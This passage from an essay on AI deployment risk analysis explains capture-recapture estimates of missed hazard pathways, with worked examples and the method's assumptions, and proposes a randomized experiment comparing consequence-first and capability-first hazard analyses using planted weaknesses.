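The 30 hazards are only the ones that somebody found. To estimate how many were missed, an analyst can compare two lists of pathways using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch and see how many have marks. If half do, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

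Suppose one analysis finds 40 pathways, an independent analysis finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The second analysis found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the pathways there are, its list of 50 implies a total of 100. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ items and share m of them,

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100.

The two lists together contain 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different pathways, so about 30 of the estimated 100 are on neither list. The first analysis found roughly 40 percent of the pathways, the second 50 percent, and the two together 70 percent. This calculation is valuable because it estimates how many pathways nobody has identified, but the estimate is rough. An overlap of 16 would have implied a total of 125, and an overlap of 25 a total of 80.

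For the collision-avoidance system, the formula gives 21 × 22 / 13, or about 36 hazards, of which six would be on neither list. Sulaman and colleagues did not include this calculation in their study, and the estimate depends on what counts as the same hazard. In their matching table, two STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to only 11 on the STPA list. If the FMEA list used the same broad categories, it would have 19 hazards, 11 of them shared. The estimate would then be 19 × 22 / 11 = 38 hazards, with eight on neither list instead of six.

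The method assumes that both analyses cover the same system and that the system does not change between them. Every item must be a real pathway, because false ones on either list make the total too large. The analysts must recognize when two descriptions refer to the same pathway. Above all, the lists must be independent, so that a pathway on the first list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second.

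Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the example had 60 more pathways that neither analysis could have found, perhaps because both teams looked only at software and these pathways involve fires, keys and cables. The two lists would be the same, so the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 160 and the combined coverage would be 44 percent instead of 70. The human-error hazards missing from the collision-avoidance study could also be ones that neither analysis could have found, in which case the estimate of 36 or 38 would leave them out.

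Shared difficulty causes the same problem in a milder form. Suppose there are 200 pathways, half of them obvious and half obscure, and each analysis finds 40 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the obscure ones. Each list then has 40 + 10 = 50 pathways. On average, the lists share 100 × 0.4² + 100 × 0.1² = 17, and the estimate is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147. The obvious pathways turn up on both lists, which makes the analysts look more thorough than they are. If p and q are the chances that the two analyses find a given pathway, the expected overlap is

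m = N × (average p × average q + covariance of p and q).

The covariance is positive when the same pathways are easy for both analyses, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks mainly at the model and the other mainly at the organization, their lists may share few pathways even if each team is thorough within its own area. Lists of 40 and 50 pathways with only five in common would imply a total of 400. Comparing a capability analysis with a backward analysis, the comparison that matters most here, may therefore overestimate the total. Comparing two teams that use the same method and have similar training is more likely to underestimate it.

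A company could still learn something from the calculation by running both kinds of comparison. If two backward teams worked separately and found few of the same pathways, that would be a clear warning that a single team's list was far from complete. A large overlap would be weaker evidence that the list was nearly complete, because both teams might have missed the same pathways. In either case, the calculation estimates the number of pathways, not how likely or harmful the missing ones are.

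### An experiment to compare the approaches

Mylius proposes a pilot study in which one or two people apply STPA inside an AI company, compare the results with what the company's current methods have found, and track the cost. The pilot would help a company decide whether to adopt STPA. It would not show whether starting from consequences works better, because the people using STPA would have extra time and could see the earlier findings from the start.

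A stronger experiment could assign 24 teams of three people at random to four groups, with 40 hours of work for each person.

| Group | First 20 hours | Next 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | Start from capabilities | Continue from capabilities |
| B | Start from consequences | Continue from consequences |
| C | Start from capabilities | Start again from consequences |
| D | Start from capabilities | Start again from capabilities, with a blank page |

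Comparing A with B tests the two starting points. Comparing C with D tests whether a backward second look adds more than a second look of any kind. Each team should use only one of these plans, unlike in the student experiment, where every group learned all three methods. People who have learned to trace an accident backward may find it hard to stop.

The organizers would build two working deployments, such as a pension agent and a coding agent. Half of the teams in each group would examine one deployment, and the other half would examine the other. All the teams would receive the same end states, documents and access to the model and staff. This would test the search for pathways but not the choice of end states, which would need a separate trial.

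Before the teams start, people with no stake in the result would plant 40 weaknesses in each deployment, covering misuse, misalignment, compromise and mistakes. The mix could decide the winner, since 30 untested backups and unclear instructions would favor the backward teams, while 30 weaknesses that required advanced hacking skill would favor the capability teams. Drawing the weaknesses from past incidents would make the mix less arbitrary, and the organizers should publish the results for each type as well as the total.

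Someone would then rewrite the lists in a common format so that judges could score them without knowing which method each team had used. A phrase like "unsafe control action" would reveal the method. The judges would count the planted weaknesses that each team found, weight them by severity, check any unplanted ones and record false alarms. Each team would also name the ten pathways it would test first. If a backward team listed 30 of the 40 weaknesses but put none of the serious ones in its top ten, it would have improved coverage, but its first tests would miss the serious weaknesses.

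The work would take 24 × 3 × 40 = 2,880 hours, or about 18 months of one person's time, plus the cost of building the deployments. That is four or five times the effort of the DeepMind review, but a large AI company could easily afford it. With six teams in each group, the experiment could detect only fairly large differences. If teams using the same approach typically found five more or fewer weaknesses than their average, a gap of three between two groups' averages could easily be luck, while a gap of six or more would be fairly convincing.

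Planted weaknesses can only represent pathways that somebody has already thought of. To test for others, the organizers could have teams analyze real deployments, then seal the teams' lists and compare them with what went wrong over the next year or two. They would need enough deployments to produce a reasonable number of incidents, and companies willing to report all of them.
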